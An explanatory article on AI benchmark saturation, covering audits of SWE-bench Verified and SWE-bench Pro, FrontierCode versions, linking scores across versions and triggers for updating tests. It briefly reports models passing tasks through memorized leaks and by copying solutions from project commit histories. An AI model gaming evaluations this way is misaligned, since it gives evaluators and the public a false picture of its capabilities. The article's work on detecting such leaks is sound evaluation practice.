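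Several common safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and varied wording didn't help either. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, although age may explain part of that too.

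Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but the latest version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks (an earlier version counted eight), which is too few to rule out that secrecy slows saturation. Secrecy prevents leaks, but it can't stop models from getting better at the tasks.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, shows why maintainers should always name a benchmark's version. Akhtar and colleagues use its first version as an example of temporary stagnation. They also list "ARC-AGI" among unsaturated benchmarks without distinguishing between versions, yet Epoch AI's fitted curve for ARC-AGI predicts a score of about 97% for Claude Fable 5.

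### Finding the cause

A high index shows only that the top models are hard to tell apart. The right response depends on the reason.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Models have mastered the tasks | The best models score near the ceiling, and do equally well on new tasks of the same kind | Stop ranking frontier models with the test and add a harder one |
| The answers or grading programs are wrong | Strong models fail the same tasks and agree with each other | Audit the test and publish a corrected version |
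| The tasks have leaked | Models can recite tasks or solutions, or do worse on new tasks | Replace the tasks, or retire the test if most have leaked |
| The test is too small | Scores are far from the ceiling, but the gaps are no larger than luck would produce | Add tasks, repeat runs and compare models task by task |

Testing a model on new tasks is the best way to tell whether a high score reflects mastery or a leak. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 old tasks and 65% on 100 new ones. The 15-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably not luck, but the new tasks might be harder. To check, the evaluator can run an older model that finished training before the original test came out. If its score drops by a similar amount, the new tasks are harder. If it does equally well on both sets, a leak is more likely.

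### SWE-bench Verified had two faults at once

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older benchmark, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

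Many of the hidden tests checked for details that the description left out. One task is to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 tasks are 16% of all 500. If models could not legitimately pass any of them, the highest legitimate score was about 84%, only three points above the best model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error rate estimate of 5–10%, which would have suggested a gap of nine to 14 points.

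The tasks had also leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized when the project introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or parts of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. The models had therefore seen some of the tasks, but the test didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

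OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Better tests would have fixed the grading in SWE-bench Verified, but models had already learned the solutions. Correcting the answer key was enough for FrontierMath because most of its problems were private.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that reject good solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. METR (2026) examined solutions that had passed and found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. An audit should therefore include tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail. Unlike human developers, the agents in METR's study could not revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show that they were incapable of acceptable work.

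### The replacement failed within months

The Center for AI Safety said in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track SWE-bench Pro on its public dashboard because models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests. The benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

The best score on the new test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this test too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

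The best score, 80.3%, should have raised suspicion by itself. Excluding broken tasks whose tests are too lenient, which raises scores, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark had faults that tend to make correct solutions fail. That suggests a ceiling of 75% to 77%, below the best score. Models must have passed some of these tasks by guessing unstated requirements or by knowing the solution.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

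### What a more careful test costs

Both benchmarks took their tasks and tests from existing projects, whose developers had written them for colleagues rather than to test AI models. For FrontierCode, developers wrote tasks specifically for the benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, using projects they maintain. The benchmark assesses whether the maintainer would accept the model's work, including its style and the tests the model writes.

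According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each solution has to pass hidden tests and is marked against weighted criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the final score is an average over five attempts. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks, so at 40 hours each they took at least 6,000 hours to write, or about three years of full-time work.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October, with tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more essential criteria. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, partly because reviews kept finding subtle cases that the accepted solution had missed. One automated audit found a security flaw in the real project.

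Of the eight models Cognition compared, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. In its November launch post, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between first and fifth place among the eight grew from 7 points on version 1.1 to 21 on version 2.0, so the new version separates the models much better. But Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, which gives outsiders a reason to check whether its criteria suit other developers' models equally well.

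### Responding to leaks

A model can learn a solution in training or find it during the test. Leaks during the test are much easier to stop. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history dated after the original issue. FrontierCode 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives a zero to any run in which the model consults a source containing the solution.

Benchmark makers have to prevent tasks from leaking into training data, because nobody can undo a leak for a model that already exists. OpenAI recommends putting public tasks behind a password and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the tasks and filter them out of their training data. Canary strings only work if every developer filters for them and everyone who copies the tasks copies the strings too. Writing new tasks privately is safer but costs more.

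LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, which limits the damage from any one leak. This doesn't prevent saturation, because new questions of the same difficulty are just as easy for a strong model. The new questions should therefore be harder when the best models approach the maximum score. Scores from different editions then can't be compared unless the maintainer links them.

### Building the next rung

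Test designers have long favoured tasks that are text-only, easy to grade, doable by an expert in a few hours at most, and done better by experts than by AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete and advised giving up at least one of the four features. It says only in general terms that this will take more time and money, but giving up each feature has its own drawbacks.

| Feature to give up | Example | Main cost |
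|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching labelled furniture parts to the steps of a manual | Someone has to produce the images, and a failure may come from poor vision instead of poor reasoning |
| Short tasks | Writing a C compiler as good as the ones people commonly use | Each attempt is expensive, so the test has few tasks and wide margins of error |
| Easy grading | Having the official judges mark AI proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts have to read every answer, and their judgements can differ |
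| Human superiority | Unsolved problems, or making a program faster than any person has | Nobody knows the ceiling, and some tasks may be impossible |

Visual tests are the easiest new tests to make. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting one in a week. On a mathematics ladder, however, such a test should be kept separate from the main sequence because it also requires vision.

Longer tasks don't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long. On GraphWalks, which tests whether models can keep track of a large amount of text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI considers repeated strategy games more promising and uses them in its EBR-bench.

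For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using existing competitions and review systems. A model could enter a short-story contest or submit an article to a law review. The maintainer then doesn't have to find judges or set standards. But such events may take place only once a year, and one acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of a model's ability.

FrontierCS 2, a new benchmark, drops the requirement that humans outperform AI on its tasks but keeps automatic grading. Researchers at Berkeley took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). An agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra came fifth with 22.

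That gap of 12.5 points is about 1.7 standard errors, less than the average gap among five equally good models. So the scores alone can't rank the top five reliably, even though the test is new and its best score is 58%. Its saturation index would already be 0.80. The test has too few tasks, and adding a hundred of the same difficulty would help more than adding harder ones.

Maintainers need to start building the next test well before the best models saturate the current one. If the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a test has a slope of 0.2, their score will rise from 50% to 90% in about nine months. A team that waits until scores reach 90% to start on new tasks will have no useful test while it writes and checks them.

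### Keeping the series continuous

Correcting a test can make AI appear to improve suddenly. Suppose that a quarter of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, and that models released in January, April and July can solve 40%, 50% and 60% of the tasks. The maintainer corrects the key in May but doesn't rerun the older models.

| Model | Old version | Corrected version | What the chart shows |
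|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| April | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| July | 45% | 60% | 60% |

The chart shows a gain of 22.5 points from April to July, three times the gain from January to April. Progress is steady on either version alone. Running all three models on both versions would have shown that the apparent acceleration came from the correction.

A harder version of a test can hide progress in the same way. FrontierCode has figures on this because Cognition ran the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

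| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

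Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 10 or 28 points when both are scored on the same version of the test, depending on the version. Someone who compared K3's 44.2% on the old version with Opus's 45.5% on the new one might call it a tie.

One model isn't enough to link the versions. A maintainer who looked only at Opus might add nine points to every new score to make it comparable with the old ones. That would put Kimi K3 at 27% on the old scale, but it scored 44%. Across all eight models, a difference of one point on version 1.1 corresponds to about 2.5 points on version 2.0, so the conversion has to rescale the scores as well as shift them.

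Even then, the match is imperfect, since SWE-2 ranks third of the eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. Either luck played a part or the versions test somewhat different skills. A maintainer should run both versions on at least five models from several developers, spread across the range of scores, and publish both sets of results.

Changes to the testing software need the same care as changes to the tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It called the new set-up version 2.0.0, reran key models and removed older results from the default chart. It used the numbers 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 for later changes that it didn't expect to affect scores, so readers can tell from the first digit which scores are comparable.

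On a scale that combines many tests, the maintainer should enter the new version as a separate test with its own difficulty and slope. The anchor models must keep their fixed values, and the old scores should stay with the old version. If the maintainer overwrote only some models' scores with corrected ones, those models would seem to have become more capable. Epoch AI avoids this for FrontierCode by listing versions 1.1 and 2.0 as separate benchmarks.

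### How often to update

Frequent updates remove errors and leaked tasks sooner, but scores from before and after each update aren't directly comparable. Once developers withdraw an old model, nobody can run it on the new version. A test that changes every month may therefore measure current models accurately but be useless for measuring progress over a year.

By contrast, a stable test's scores are easy to compare, but they may measure the wrong thing, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues worry especially about governments, which need stable measurements and often can't update their lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks stop being useful. If models saturate a flawed test, officials may wrongly conclude that they know what the models can do.

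For most ladders, a reasonable compromise is to collect corrections and release one or two numbered versions a year. The maintainer can list errors publicly as soon as experts confirm them, but leave the official scores unchanged until the next version. A fault that changes the ranking of leading models should be corrected sooner. If the maintainer has kept every answer, regrading takes little work, as it did when Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath's grading program.

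Keeping a core of tasks unchanged from one version of a benchmark to the next makes scores easier to compare across versions. If the same model's score on the core changes between versions, the cause must be a change in the testing set-up or chance. The core tasks stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak, and the maintainer should keep them private and replace them gradually.

A test can be retired from the rankings without being deleted. A saturated test with sound answers is still worth running occasionally, but one with many leaked tasks is worth keeping only as a frozen archive of tasks, settings and scores.

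### Triggers to set in advance

Maintainers should decide what will prompt a change to a test before they see which company's models would benefit. Doing so also prevents what happened with Open Problems, where Epoch AI removed two problems as not notable enough after AI had solved them. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a small or expensive test may need different ones.

| Trigger | Action |
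|---|---|
| The best score passes 50% | Start writing the next rung |
| The gap between the top five models is below 2.3 standard errors | Stop ranking them by this test alone, and look for the cause |
| The best score is above the estimated ceiling | Check for leaks and lenient grading before publishing it |
| Two strong models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the key | Have an expert solve the task independently |
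| Six months have passed since the last audit | Check 50 random tasks, including ones that models pass |
| Experts confirm errors in more than 2% of tasks, or any error that changes the top ranks | Publish a numbered correction and regrade the stored answers |
| A model recites a private task or solution | Remove the task and compare scores on old and new tasks |
| A new version is ready | Run at least five models on both versions and publish all the scores |
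| A developer announces the withdrawal of an old model | Run it on the current version while it is still available |
| The top models have mastered a sound test | Move it to a yearly check |
| Most of a test's tasks have leaked | Freeze it and stop adding scores |
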